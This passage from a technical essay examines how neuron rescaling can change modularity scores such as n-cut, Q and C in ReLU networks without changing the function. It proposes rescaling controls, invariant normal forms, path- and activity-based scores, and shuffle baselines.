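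The same trick works on any matrix between two hidden ReLU layers that has at least one non-zero weight inside a cluster. We choose such a weight, then multiply the outgoing weights of the neuron that sends it and the incoming weights of the neuron that receives it by $t$. The chosen weight grows by $t^2$, the other weights of those two neurons in this matrix grow by $t$, and the rest stay the same. After squaring, the chosen weight grows like $t^4$ and everything else like $t^2$ at most, so $C$ tends to 1 as $t$ increases. If we choose a non-zero weight between clusters instead, $C$ tends to 0. $C$ never reaches either limit unless it started there, because rescaling cannot turn a non-zero weight into zero.

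The first and last matrices of a network are safer, since one side of each has no constants. For the first matrix, write $C_j$ for the share of neuron $j$'s squared incoming weight that comes from its own cluster, and $n_j$ for its total squared incoming weight. Rescaling gives

$$C = \frac{\sum_j c_j^2\, n_j\, C_j}{\sum_j c_j^2\, n_j}$$

This is a weighted average of the $C_j$. The constants change the weighting, so $C$ can approach the share of the best single neuron but cannot exceed it. How tight this bound is depends on the network. With 784 inputs in two equal clusters and 256 hidden neurons with random Gaussian weights, the best neuron's share would typically be about 0.57, so rescaling could add only about 0.07 to a $C$ of 0.5. In a heavily pruned network, a neuron's few remaining connections may all happen to lie inside its cluster, in which case its share is 1 and the bound sets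 no useful limit.

N-cut is harder to lower artificially with this second kind of rescaling. For the a/b split it falls only from 1.00 to 0.89, because scaling up one pair of neurons doesn't isolate the other cluster, whose connections now lead mostly outside it. The table shows the better of the two splits' scores for n-cut and $Q$, and $C$ computed over all three matrices.

| Weights of the small network | Function | N-cut (lower is better) | Q (higher is better) | C (higher is better) |
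|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | $4r$ at both outputs | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Layers at 10, 0.1 and 1 | the same | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Layers at 10, 0.01 and 10 | the same | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One neuron rescaled on each side of the middle matrix | the same | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Cross-connections at 0.1 | different | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.99 |

None of the rescaled rows beats the last row on all three scores. Reporting several scores therefore gives some protection, but only against rescalings chosen to improve just one of them.

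### Why dividing by the total weight does not help

All three scores are ratios of weight to weight, which corrects for only one kind of rescaling. If we double every weight in the network, the numerators and denominators grow by the same factor and every score stays the same.

Doubling every weight changes the network's function, so it isn't a neuron rescaling. In the small network it multiplies the outputs by eight, because each path from input to output runs through three weights. A neuron rescaling preserves the function, but its factor $c_j/c_i$ differs from one connection to the next, and no ratio of sums cancels it. The division therefore keeps the scores fixed when every weight is doubled, but not when neurons are rescaled.

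### The rescaling-only control

The worked examples use large constants and a network built for the purpose. For a trained network, the useful question is how far its own score can move, and this is cheap to measure:

1. Freeze the trained network. Give each hidden neuron $i$ a number $s_i$, starting at 0, and let its rescaling constant be $\exp(s_i)$. The exponential keeps every constant positive, and $s_i = 0$ leaves the neuron alone. Inputs and outputs keep $s = 0$.
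2. Multiply the weight from $i$ to $j$ by $\exp(s_j - s_i)$ and the bias of $j$ by $\exp(s_j)$, and compute the score from the result.
3. Improve the score by gradient descent on the $s_i$ alone. If an algorithm chose the clusters in the original measurement, run it again from time to time, and always at the end, with the same settings.
4. Run the original and the rescaled network on the same test data and confirm that their outputs agree up to rounding error. If they don't, someone has probably forgotten the biases or overlooked a connection.
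5. Repeat the search in the other direction, making the score as bad as possible, and report the whole range.

The constants need a limit, because n-cut and $C$ often have no best value, only one that they approach as the constants run off to infinity. It is more informative to report the range for several limits. For the small network, if every constant has to lie between $1/b$ and $b$, the exact answers are:

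| Limit $b$ | Lowest n-cut of the depth split | Range of C for the middle matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no rescaling) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 to 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0002 to 0.9998 |

Rescaling constants between one half and 2 are enough to produce a better n-cut than that of the network with real clusters. Rescaling will probably change the scores of a large trained network less, at least for $C$, because the squared weight is spread over many thousands of connections and no single connection can dominate the sum without a very large constant.

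*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) describes two separate ways to rescale a convolutional network with batch normalisation without changing its output. The first is to multiply a convolutional layer by any positive constant, which needs no compensating change because the normalisation that follows divides the constant out. The second is to multiply the normalisation's learned parameters by a constant and divide the next convolutional layer by it. The graph of Filan and colleagues already accounts for the first, since it divides each weight by the channel's standard deviation, which grows along with the weight. The second is equivalent to neuron rescaling, so in step 2 the constants $\exp(s_i)$ should go on the normalisation's parameters for these networks.

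The control follows from the symmetry, but it does not seem to be an established test for modularity scores. The closest published work is on PAC-Bayes bounds, which are guaranteed upper limits on how often a network with randomly disturbed weights will be wrong on new data. Such a bound includes a term for how far the distribution of the weights after training is from one fixed in advance, and rescaling changes that term. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, kept the function fixed and optimised only the rescaling constants. For fully connected networks on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the term typically shrank to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half. Some bounds fell from above 1, where they guarantee nothing, to below 1.

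So rescaling alone can change a quantity computed from the weights of real trained networks by a factor of two or more. A PAC-Bayes bound is valid at every rescaling, so finding the rescaling that gives the best bound is a real gain, whereas an n-cut that improves through rescaling is only a sign that the n-cut was a poor measure of modularity.

Under the usual assumptions of Rouchouse and colleagues, their objective is also strictly convex in the logarithms of the constants, so it has a single minimum, and updating one neuron at a time always finds it. Modularity scores lack this guarantee. Scaling up any one in-cluster weight can push $C$ towards 1, and each weight offers a separate route, so a search over the $s_i$ may stop before it reaches the most extreme score. The true range is therefore at least as wide as the one the search reports, and it makes sense to run the search from several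 starting points.

### Reading the control beside a penalty's gain

Suppose a modularity penalty improves the average n-cut. The control is to rescale the networks trained without the penalty and measure how much their n-cut improves. If rescaling alone improves it as much as the penalty did, the gain in the score is no evidence of a structural change. There may still have been one, but showing it would require evidence other than the score. If rescaling within generous limits reproduces only a small part of the gain, most of the gain must have another cause.

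Cases in between are harder to interpret, because the two effects aren't additive and we can't subtract one from the other. It is better to run the control on the penalised networks as well. If the worst score that rescaling can give the penalised networks is better than the best it can give the others, the two groups differ in more than scale. This will almost never happen for n-cut or for $C$ between hidden layers if the rescaling constants are unlimited, so whoever reports the result should explain how they chose the limit. One reasonable choice is the spread of scales in the trained networks, for instance in the ratio of each neuron's incoming $L_2$ norm to its outgoing one.

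The published gains are small enough that rescaling could account for a meaningful part of them. Filan and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and measured them with 12 clusters. Their penalty lowered the average n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93 without pruning, and from 7.11 to 5.51 with it. As a crude estimate of the effect of rescaling, suppose all weights are equal and every cluster has an equal part of each layer, which gives an n-cut of 11. If rescaling then shrinks one of the inner matrices to almost nothing, the network splits into two halves. Each half can hold six clusters with an n-cut of 5, for a total of 10. Constants on whole layers alone therefore lower the n-cut by about 1, close to the 1.09 that the penalty achieved without pruning. Real networks start below 11, partly because the algorithm already exploits depth, so the true drop could be smaller,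 although constants on single neurons could make it larger.

Filan and colleagues reset these penalised networks after each step to keep them from drifting towards scales that improved their scores. They describe the reset as part of applying the penalty, so the networks trained without the penalty seem to have kept whatever scales training left them with. If so, the comparison is between networks in one fixed scaling and networks in another. The control would show whether the difference is large enough to worry about.

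A network's starting weights can influence its neurons' scales throughout training. In *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino explain that gradient descent with very small steps preserves one quantity for each hidden neuron, the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Actual training takes larger steps, so it preserves this quantity only roughly.

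### The same problem with sharp minima

Researchers studying generalisation, the ability of a trained network to do well on new data, encountered this symmetry some years earlier. A popular explanation for generalisation was that training tends to end in flat minima, which are settings of the weights around which the loss hardly rises. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that rescaling can make most measures of flatness meaningless.

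Suppose we multiply all the weights of one layer by a constant $\alpha$ and divide those of the next layer by $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the first layer's weights shrink to a tenth of their size, so a perturbation of fixed size is ten times as large relative to them. The curvature of the loss in those directions grows by $1/\alpha^2$, here a factor of 100. Unless the minimum has no curvature at all, we can therefore make its sharpest direction arbitrarily sharp without changing the function.

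Another measure failed in the opposite way. It defined flatness as the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays almost constant. Rescaling can move the weights arbitrarily far without changing the loss, so this volume is infinite for every minimum, and all minima count as equally flat.

Dinh and colleagues argued that flatness, as people had defined it, could not explain why some minima generalise well. They did not deny that the minima found by standard training tend to be flatter when they generalise well. Similarly, the examples above show what rescaling can do to n-cut and $C$, but ordinary training may do much less, so a raw score could still correlate with real structure across a set of similar networks. Rescaling affects both measurements in a test of whether modular networks sit in flatter minima, because the same constants change the modularity score and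 the flatness.

Later papers responded with measures that rescaling cannot change. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) states as a theorem that if a measure is not invariant under rescaling, some other network computes the same function but has a different value of the measure. This is little more than the definition restated, but it also applies to modularity scores. *ASAM* (2021) proposes an "adaptive" sharpness and attributes much of the weak correlation between ordinary sharpness and generalisation to the dependence on scale. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) offers a measure that is invariant to the transformation of Dinh and colleagues, which rescales whole layers. A modularity score must also be invariant to rescaling single neurons, because $C$ for a single matrix does not change when a whole layer is multiplied by a constant, yet it rose from 0.5 to 0.98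 when we rescaled single neurons.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) calls rescaling invariance necessary but not sufficient for a sharpness measure, since many invariant measures exist and they differ in how well they track generalisation. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats it as desirable but not required, on the grounds that rescaling is only one of many ways to change the weights without changing the function.

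The case for invariance is also slightly different for modularity than for generalisation. Two networks that compute the same function must generalise equally well, but one could be modular and the other not, because modularity concerns how a network computes its function. The argument for ignoring neuron rescaling therefore has to be narrower. Rescaling changes only the unit in which each neuron's output is expressed. Every neuron still responds to every input as it did before, up to a constant factor, and every connection still supplies the same fraction of the receiving neuron's input.

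A difference in scale can become a real difference in structure if someone then changes the network based on the sizes of its weights. Many pruning methods delete the smallest weights, and which weights are smallest depends on the scaling. In the rescaled middle matrix, whose weights are 100, 10, 10 and 1, these methods would first delete the weight of 1, which is the only connection inside cluster b. Two networks that compute the same function before pruning can therefore compute different functions afterwards.

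## Scores and normal forms that rescaling cannot change

Two methods prevent neuron rescaling from changing a modularity score. The first converts every network to one agreed scaling, called its normal form, before computing the score. The second computes the score from quantities in which the rescaling constants cancel, such as products of weights along a path.

### Fixing the incoming norms

Filan and colleagues use a normal form to keep their modularity penalty honest during training. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, his doctoral dissertation, sets it out again as Algorithm 2. The algorithm goes through the hidden layers from first to last and treats each neuron as follows:

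1. Put the neuron's incoming weights and its bias into one vector $v$ and compute its norm, $x = \sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}$.
2. If $x$ is not zero, multiply the incoming weights and the bias by $\sqrt{2}/x$, which gives them a joint norm of $\sqrt{2}$.
3. Multiply the outgoing weights by $x/\sqrt{2}$.

The target of $\sqrt{2}$ comes from He initialisation, a common method for setting random starting weights. It gives each of a neuron's $n$ incoming weights a variance of $2/n$, so their squares add up to about 2. This variance keeps signals roughly the same size from one ReLU layer to the next.

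When $x$ is not zero, the three steps are equivalent to neuron rescaling with $c = \sqrt{2}/x$. When $x$ is zero, the neuron's incoming weights and bias are all zero, so it always outputs zero. Step 3 then sets its outgoing weights to zero, which removes meaningless edges from the graph without changing the network's function.

The result is the same for a network and any rescaled copy of it. In the first hidden layer, a neuron with vector $v$ in the original has vector $cv$ in the copy, where $c > 0$. Both become $\sqrt{2}\,v/\lVert v\rVert$ because $c$ cancels. The neuron's outgoing weights are $c$ times smaller in the copy, but step 3 multiplies them by a number $c$ times larger, so $c$ cancels there too. The two networks can now differ only by constants on later layers, and the same argument removes those one layer at a time. The order matters because normalising a layer changes the incoming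 weights of the next layer but not those of any earlier one.

In the small network with twelve weights of 1, every hidden neuron has incoming weights $(1, 1)$, whose norm is already $\sqrt{2}$, so the network is its own normal form. The version with layer weights of 10, 0.1 and 1, which had an n-cut of 0.05, returns to this form in one pass. Rescaling the first hidden layer lowers its incoming weights from 10 to 1 and raises the middle weights from 0.1 to 1, so the second hidden layer needs no change.

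The version that raised $C$ to 0.98 takes two steps to normalise. Its middle matrix holds 100, 10, 10 and 1. First-layer neuron a has incoming weights of 0.1, so the algorithm multiplies them by 10 and divides the neuron's outgoing weights by 10. Second-layer neuron a then has incoming weights of 10 and 10, and neuron b has 1 and 1. In the second step, the algorithm divides second-layer neuron a's incoming weights by 10 and multiplies its outgoing weights of 0.1 by 10. All twelve weights are then 1 again, and $C$ is 0.5.

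Algorithm 2 makes one pass over the weights, which takes almost no time, so researchers can apply it to a trained ReLU network just before measuring it. This does not seem to be standard practice. HumanCompatibleAI's *nn-clustering-pytorch* (2020), a public code repository for this research, mentions normalised weights only in connection with the training penalty.

Algorithm 2 has three weaknesses, all of which come from choices that rescaling does not determine. The first is that two classifiers that differ only in the size of their outputs can get different n-cuts, because the normal form moves the scale of the normalised layers into the last weight matrix. Multiplying all of a classifier's outputs by 10 does not change which output is largest, so the classifier still picks the same class. But it makes the weights in the last matrix of the normal form ten times as large, which lowers the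 n-cut of the split by depth from 0.67 to 0.38 in the small network.

The target norm has a similar effect. With a target of 1 instead of $\sqrt{2}$, the small network's three matrices have weights of 0.71, 0.71 and 2, and the n-cut of the split by depth is 0.48. The result is equally invariant to rescaling with either target. Computing $C$ for a single matrix avoids both problems, because $C$ does not change when the whole matrix is multiplied by one number.

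The third weakness is that the norm includes the bias, so a large bias makes a neuron's normalised edges lighter even though the graph doesn't represent biases. Biases also depend on how the inputs are coded. If the small network's inputs run from 0 to 1 and we subtract 0.5 from each, every first-layer neuron needs a bias of 1 to compute what it did before. Its norm rises to $\sqrt{3}$ and its normalised weights fall from 1 to 0.82. Leaving the bias out of the norm avoids this and is also invariant, as long as the bias is still multiplied by the same constant as the weights.

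### Balancing incoming and outgoing norms

Another normal form gives each hidden neuron equal incoming and outgoing norms. If the incoming norm is $p$ and the outgoing norm is $q$, rescaling by $c$ turns them into $cp$ and $q/c$, which are equal when $c = \sqrt{q/p}$.

Nurisso and colleagues prove a more general result for networks with one hidden layer. If $p$ and $q$ are nonzero, exactly one positive constant $c$ gives the difference $c^2p^2 - q^2/c^2$ any chosen value, because the difference increases continuously from minus infinity to plus infinity as $c$ grows and so takes every value once. The balanced form is the case where the difference is zero.

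Their setting has only one hidden layer because its neurons share no weights. In a deeper network, a weight between two hidden layers is outgoing for one neuron and incoming for another, so balancing one neuron upsets its neighbours. Going round all the neurons again and again still works. Write each rescaling constant as $\exp(s_i)$, with $s = 0$ for inputs and outputs. The sum of all squared weights after rescaling is

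$$S = \sum_{i \to j} w_{ij}^2 \, e^{2(s_j - s_i)}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. The slope of $S$ with respect to $s_k$ is twice the difference between neuron $k$'s squared incoming and outgoing norms, so a network is balanced exactly where $S$ is flat in every direction. Each term of the sum is convex in the $s_i$. If every hidden neuron also lies on some path of non-zero weights from an input to an output, $S$ has a single lowest point. Balancing one neuron moves it to the lowest point along its own $s_k$, so repeated sweeps approach the overall minimum. Biases fit in as weights from an extra input that always equals 1.

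Invariance follows because networks that differ only by neuron rescaling share the same set of rescaled versions, and only one network in that set has the smallest sum of squares.

Computing the balanced form takes several sweeps instead of one pass, but this is still very little compute compared with training. The balanced form also handles the scale of the outputs better. In a balanced network without biases, multiplying the outputs by 10 multiplies each of the $L$ weight matrices by the same factor, $10^{1/L}$, which leaves n-cut, $Q$ and $C$ unchanged.

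The usual regulariser penalises the sum of squared weights, and the balanced version of a network has the smallest such sum of all its rescaled versions. Long training with this regulariser should therefore bring a network close to balance, and its raw score close to its balanced score. A network trained without it may keep roughly the imbalance of its starting weights.

Putting a trained network into normal form cannot change what it computes, but it can change the result of further training. Nurisso and colleagues give an example with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, trained to compute $-(x_1 + x_2)$. The task requires at least one negative outgoing weight, and both started out positive. In a network with a single output, gradient descent with very small steps cannot flip the sign of a neuron's outgoing weight if that weight is larger than the norm of the neuron's incoming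 weights. When they rescaled both neurons so that the outgoing weight was slightly larger than the incoming norm, the network never learned the task. When one neuron had a slightly larger incoming norm instead, its outgoing weight changed sign and the network learned the task.

### How much the choice of normal form matters

Two invariant scores can disagree about the same network. Take two hidden neurons, a and b, that feed two outputs, also a and b. Neuron a has an incoming norm of 1/3 and outgoing weights of 3 to its own output and 1 to the other. Neuron b has an incoming norm of 1 and outgoing weights of 1 and 1. The in-cluster share of the outgoing matrix then depends on the scaling:

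| Scaling of the hidden neurons | C of the outgoing matrix |
|---|---|
| As given | 0.83 |
| Incoming norms of 1 | 0.64 |
| Balanced | 0.67 |
| Outgoing norms of 1 | 0.70 |

For example, with incoming norms of 1, neuron a's outgoing weights become 1 and 1/3, and $C = (1 + 1)/(1 + 1/9 + 1 + 1) = 0.64$.

Neuron a sends 90% of its squared outgoing weight to its own cluster and neuron b sends 50%, whatever their scales. $C$ is a weighted average of these figures, as it is in a network's first matrix, so rescaling could produce any value between 0.5 and 0.9. A normal form fixes how much each neuron counts, which gives one value in this range, but the network's function doesn't determine which weighting is right. Setting both neurons' outgoing norms to 1 gives the plain average.

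The three normal forms agree fairly well in this example, and all of them show that the raw 0.83 depends heavily on neuron a's scale. They can differ more for matrices between two hidden layers, which have rescaling constants on both sides. It is sensible to report the score under at least two normal forms, because if a network counts as modular under one and not under another, the conclusion depends on a convention.

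### Products along paths

Rescaling does not change the product of the weights along a path from an input to an output, so a score built from these products needs no normal form. With two hidden layers, rescaling multiplies the three weights on a path by $c_i$, $d_j/c_i$ and $1/d_j$, whose product is 1.

According to Nurisso and colleagues, an early use of this symmetry in training was the rescaling-invariant regulariser that Neyshabur and colleagues published in 2015 with the Path-SGD method. The weight of a path is the product of the absolute values of the weights along it. For modularity, the natural quantity is the share of total path weight carried by paths that stay inside one cluster throughout.

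Listing the paths is out of the question in a large network, since their number multiplies with every layer, but matrix multiplication adds them up without listing them. Let $|W_l|$ be the $l$-th weight matrix with absolute values, and let $M_l$ be the same matrix with every entry between different clusters set to zero. With $\mathbf{1}$ for a vector of ones,

$$\text{path share} = \frac{\mathbf{1}^{\top} M_3 M_2 M_1 \mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{\top} |W_3|\,|W_2|\,|W_1|\,\mathbf{1}}$$

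Each half of the fraction costs about as much as running the network on one example.

The small network has $2^4 = 16$ paths, one for each choice of a or b in its four layers, and each path has weight 1. Only two of them, all-a and all-b, stay in one cluster, so the path share is $2/16 = 0.125$. Every rescaled version of the network has the same share. With cross-connections of 0.1, the two single-cluster paths still have a total weight of 2, but the total for all 16 paths falls to $2 \times 1.1^3 \approx 2.66$, so the share rises to 0.75.

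Path share falls with depth because a path can leave its cluster at every layer, which is why it looks low here even though $C$ is 0.99. In a network with $L$ weight matrices, $k$ equal clusters and no structure, path share is $k^{-L}$, or about one in 250,000 for twelve clusters and five matrices. Taking the $L$-th root makes the figures easier to read. The two small networks then score 0.50 and 0.91, and 0.91 is exactly the fraction of absolute weight inside the clusters.

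Path share is also too strict when two modules use the same pixels or contribute to the same output, because it makes little sense to assign those inputs and outputs to one cluster. One can use $M_l$ only for the matrices between hidden layers and $|W_l|$ for the first and last. The constants still cancel because every path still runs from an input to an output. Starting the paths at the first hidden layer instead would not work, because that layer's constants would not cancel.

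The score above assumes that we already have clusters. Paths can also supply an invariant graph in which to find them. Let $p_i$ be the total weight of all paths from the inputs to neuron $i$, and $q_j$ the total weight of all paths from neuron $j$ to the outputs. The paths that use the connection from $i$ to $j$ have a total weight of

$$F_{ij} = p_i \, |w_{ij}| \, q_j$$

Rescaling multiplies the three factors by $c_i$, $c_j/c_i$ and $1/c_j$, so $F_{ij}$ does not change. Using $F_{ij}$ as the edge weight makes the clustering, n-cut and $Q$ invariant.

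This graph also limits the problem with splits by depth. Every path crosses every weight matrix once, so all the matrices have the same total edge weight. The n-cut of a split between two whole layers therefore depends only on the number of layers on each side. It is 0.67 for the split through the middle of any network with two hidden layers, and 0.40 for the corresponding split with four. Such a split may still score better than the one an observer wants, but training can no longer improve its score. Nurisso and colleagues also cite a 2020 pruning method by Tanaka and colleagues that draws on the rescaling symmetry and conserves "synaptic flow", so the idea of following a flow through the weights has already been used for pruning.

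Silent neurons and cancelling connections still distort path-based scores, as they do any score computed from the weights alone. Path-based scores also depend on the units of the inputs. If an input length is recorded in millimetres instead of metres, its outgoing weights must be a thousand times smaller for the network to compute the same function, which shrinks the weight of every path from that input.

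### Scaling edges by activity

Both the silent neuron and the units problem call for data. A natural construction is to run the network on a data set and weight each connection by how much it can move the receiving neuron:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{|w_{ij}|\,\sigma(h_i)}{\sigma(z_j)}$$

Here $h_i$ is the output of the sending neuron, $z_j$ is the sum inside the receiving neuron before its ReLU, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the data. Rescaling multiplies $|w_{ij}|$ by $c_j/c_i$, $\sigma(h_i)$ by $c_i$ and $\sigma(z_j)$ by $c_j$. The top and bottom of the fraction are both multiplied by $c_j$, so the fraction does not change.

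If the sending neurons vary independently, the squares of a neuron's incoming edges add up to 1, and each square is the fraction of the neuron's variance that comes through that connection. The units of measurement of the inputs and the overall size of the outputs cancel in the same way as rescaling constants.

The small network with cross-connections of 0.1 and a silent neuron b in its first hidden layer had a raw $C$ of 0.99. Algorithm 2 does not help, because $C$ for the middle matrix is still 0.98 afterwards. With activity-scaled edges, neuron b's outgoing connections have weight 0 because its output never varies. First-layer neuron a, through weights of 1 and 0.1, accounts for all the variation in what the two neurons of the second hidden layer receive, so both of these edges have weight 1. One lies inside a cluster and the other crosses between clusters, so $C$ for the middle matrix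 drops to 0.50.

A silent neuron's incoming edges need separate treatment because its weighted input sum still varies even though its output doesn't. The simplest treatment is to delete any neuron whose output is constant on the data and, if that constant is non-zero, add its contribution to the next layer's biases.

All of this takes a single run over the data. For networks with batch normalisation, the spread of each channel before its ReLU is usually available already, and Filan and colleagues divide by it when they build their graph. They do not correct for the spread of the sender's output, which is also needed.

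Because the score now depends on the data, a module that handles rare inputs will seem weakly connected on ordinary data. A neuron that outputs 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.03, while one that outputs 1 half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5. Their outgoing edges therefore differ by a factor of 16 even when the weights are equal. When senders are correlated, their contributions can also reinforce or cancel each other, so the squares no longer add up to 1. In the small network with equal weights, both senders in the first hidden layer always output the same number, so each edge into the next layer has weight 0.5 and the two squares add up to only 0.5.

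### Derivatives and interventions

One can also use derivatives to measure directly how much one part of a network responds to small changes in another. Derivatives take account of which ReLU neurons are active on a given input. Between neighbouring layers they add little to the weights, because the derivative of $z_j$ with respect to $h_i$ is the weight $w_{ij}$. They are more useful for neurons several layers apart, where they combine the effects of all the paths in between, including effects that cancel.

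Rescaling changes raw derivatives as well as raw weights. If it multiplies neuron $i$'s output by $c$ and divides the neuron's outgoing weights by $c$, the derivative of the network's output with respect to neuron $i$'s output is also divided by $c$. Multiplying the derivative by the neuron's output, or by the spread of that output, cancels $c$. An intervention that sets the neuron's output to zero has the same effect at every scaling, because $c \cdot 0 = 0$, but one that sets it to 1 does not.

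| Measurement | Effect of neuron rescaling | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of hidden neuron $j$ with respect to hidden neuron $i$ | Multiplies it by $c_j/c_i$ | Multiply by $i$'s spread, divide by $j$'s |
| Derivative of an output with respect to hidden neuron $i$ | Divides it by $c_i$ | Multiply by $i$'s output or its spread |
| Change in the output after setting $i$ to zero or to its average | None | None needed |
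| Change in the output after adding noise of a fixed size to $i$ | Changes it | Make the noise proportional to $i$'s spread |
| Change in hidden neuron $j$ after an intervention elsewhere | Multiplies it by $c_j$ | Divide by $j$'s spread |

Derivatives take little compute for a single output but a lot to cover every pair of neurons. They also miss large effects. An inactive ReLU neuron has a derivative of zero, even if a slightly larger input would switch it on. Interventions can detect these effects, but each one requires running the network over the data separately.

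### Counting the information that groups exchange

CallumMcDougall and his co-authors want a measure based on mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The number of bits does not follow the size of the weights. A neuron that reacts only to whether a signal is above zero receives 1 bit if the signal is positive on half of all inputs, and 0.47 bits if it is positive on nine in ten.

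Ordinary mutual information would link the separate routes for ducks and shadows, but subtracting the part that the input explains also removes real connections. Suppose neuron B outputs a third of the input and neuron C adds B's output to the input. C uses B's output, but the input determines that output exactly, so the subtraction leaves zero. The same is true of every pair of neurons in a network without randomness.

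Their way out is the intervention mentioned earlier, with B's forced values drawn at the frequencies that B shows when the network runs normally. The proposed information from B to C is

$$I(B\!:\!C) = \sum_{b,c} P_B(b)\,P_C(c \mid do(B = b))\,\log_2 \frac{P_C(c \mid do(B = b))}{P_C(c)}$$

where $do(B = b)$ means that someone has forced B to the value $b$. Rescaling a neuron only relabels its values and leaves their probabilities alone, so the quantity is invariant in principle. In practice the activations are continuous and one has to sort them into buckets, for example ten. Buckets with fixed edges, such as 0 to 0.1, would bring the dependence on scale back. Edges at each neuron's own percentiles keep it out.

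This gives the information exchanged between two groups. The proposed modularity score is the average of this quantity over many partitions of the network, divided by the smallest value. A high score means that the groups in the best partition exchange unusually little information. Trying every partition would take far too much computation, so the proposal includes sampling partitions and guiding most of the search with a measure that is faster to compute, perhaps one based on weights. CallumMcDougall and his co-authors were unsure which values B should take, and how to treat groups that span several layers and send information both ways.

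### Units other than neurons

Everything so far treats neurons as the parts to group, but Filan doubts that the graph should have one node per neuron. He suggests two alternatives from interpretability research. One uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which expresses activity as a sum of non-negative patterns, to find a better set of directions in the space of activity. The other trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct the activity from a few active features at a time.

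Neither alternative removes the scaling problem. Methods like these usually find directions that reproduce the activity with a small squared error, and making a neuron's outputs ten times as large makes its contribution to that error a hundred times as large. Rescaling neurons first can therefore change the directions the method finds, and so change the graph. Dividing each neuron's activity by its spread beforehand prevents this.

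*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) has a wider aim than the measures above: a "fully parameterisation-invariant representation" of a network. Degeneracy means that many parameter settings give the same behaviour, and neuron rescaling is one source of it. The paper adapts singular learning theory, which measures how broad the low-loss region around a solution is, to define an effective parameter count, the number of parameters that matter to the computation. A fully invariant representation would need no special correction for rescaling, because it would not depend on the choice of weights at all. The measures above are invariant to neuron rescaling but can still change when, for example, someone duplicates a neuron.

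### When the measures disagree

Invariance to rescaling rules out one kind of false result, but many measures are invariant, and they do not all find the same modules. The best published evidence comes from *Clustering units in neural networks*, which compared methods that group neurons by upstream information (about the network's inputs) with methods that group them by downstream information (about its outputs). Methods within each family usually agreed about the clusters, but there was little agreement between the two families. The paper suggests that modules reflecting input structure and modules reflecting output structure may be separate goals.

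On this view, part of the disagreement is real, and a better algorithm will not resolve it. Two neurons can respond to the same feature of an image but contribute to different outputs, so they belong in the same module by one criterion and in different modules by the other. A researcher then has to say which kind of module the claim is about.

Measures can disagree about whether a network has any modules at all. CallumMcDougall and his co-authors wrote in 2022 that measures based on the norms of weight matrices and measures based on derivatives seemed to give very different answers. One could show statistically significant modularity in a network where the other showed none. They described this as a provisional impression and gave no figures, so it is hard to know how often it happened or how large the networks were. Some of the conflict could come from neuron scales, which affect both raw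 weights and raw derivatives. Repeating the comparison with both measures in a form that rescaling cannot change would test this, and it would take little compute on small networks.

A footnote in the same paper also includes a warning from Filan about his own group's results. After measuring n-cuts, the group reportedly reran the experiments with a different measure and found no more modularity than chance would produce. This second-hand remark does not name the other measure or the networks it covered, and a primary record of the experiment is hard to find. It deserves some weight because Filan had no interest in undermining the finding, but it cannot show which measure was at fault.

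Filan's dissertation, two years later, still concludes from the n-cut that trained networks are often more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights. It also recommends trying other clustering algorithms and judging them by the quality of the clusters and how specialised the clusters' functions are. CallumMcDougall and his co-authors propose that researchers apply every measure to one very simple trained network, draw the partitions, and then try to build networks that make each measure give misleading results. Neuron rescaling is an easy way to build such networks for n-cut and $C$. For the invariant measures, researchers would have to try silent neurons, cancelling paths and unrepresentative data instead.

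## Comparing a network with shuffled and untrained ones

An n-cut of 8.9 can be good for one network and poor for another, even with the same number of clusters. Filan and colleagues measured untrained networks with 12 clusters. The n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4 for fully connected networks with four hidden layers, between 10.90 and 10.95 for small convolutional networks, and between 8.45 and 8.63 for VGGs, a larger convolutional design. A VGG with random weights therefore has a lower, and so better, n-cut than a trained fully connected network that scores 8.9.

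The spread of weight sizes also affects the n-cut. Cutting connections with small weights adds little to it, so a pruned network will usually have a lower n-cut than an unpruned one, regardless of what it has learned.

Filan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of clusterability. Absolute clusterability is the network's n-cut, and comparing it with the n-cuts of untrained networks of the same design shows whether training improved clusterability. Relative clusterability compares the trained network's n-cut with those of shuffled copies, which have the same weights in each layer but in random positions.

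### The shuffle baseline

The procedure is short, and HumanCompatibleAI's public code has a script for it:

1. Cluster the trained network and compute its score.
2. Randomly permute all the entries of each weight matrix, one layer at a time. For a convolutional network, permute the edges between channels instead.
3. Cluster the shuffled network afresh, with the same settings, and compute its score.
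4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 50 times.
5. Report the z-score and the one-sided p-value.

Step 3 clusters each shuffled network again because the algorithm finds some accidental clusters in any random network. If we reused the trained network's clusters, the shuffled networks would look less modular than they are.

Write $s$ for the trained network's n-cut, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the shuffles' n-cuts, $m$ for the number of shuffles, and $b$ for the number of shuffles that score as low as $s$ or lower. Then

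$$z = \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

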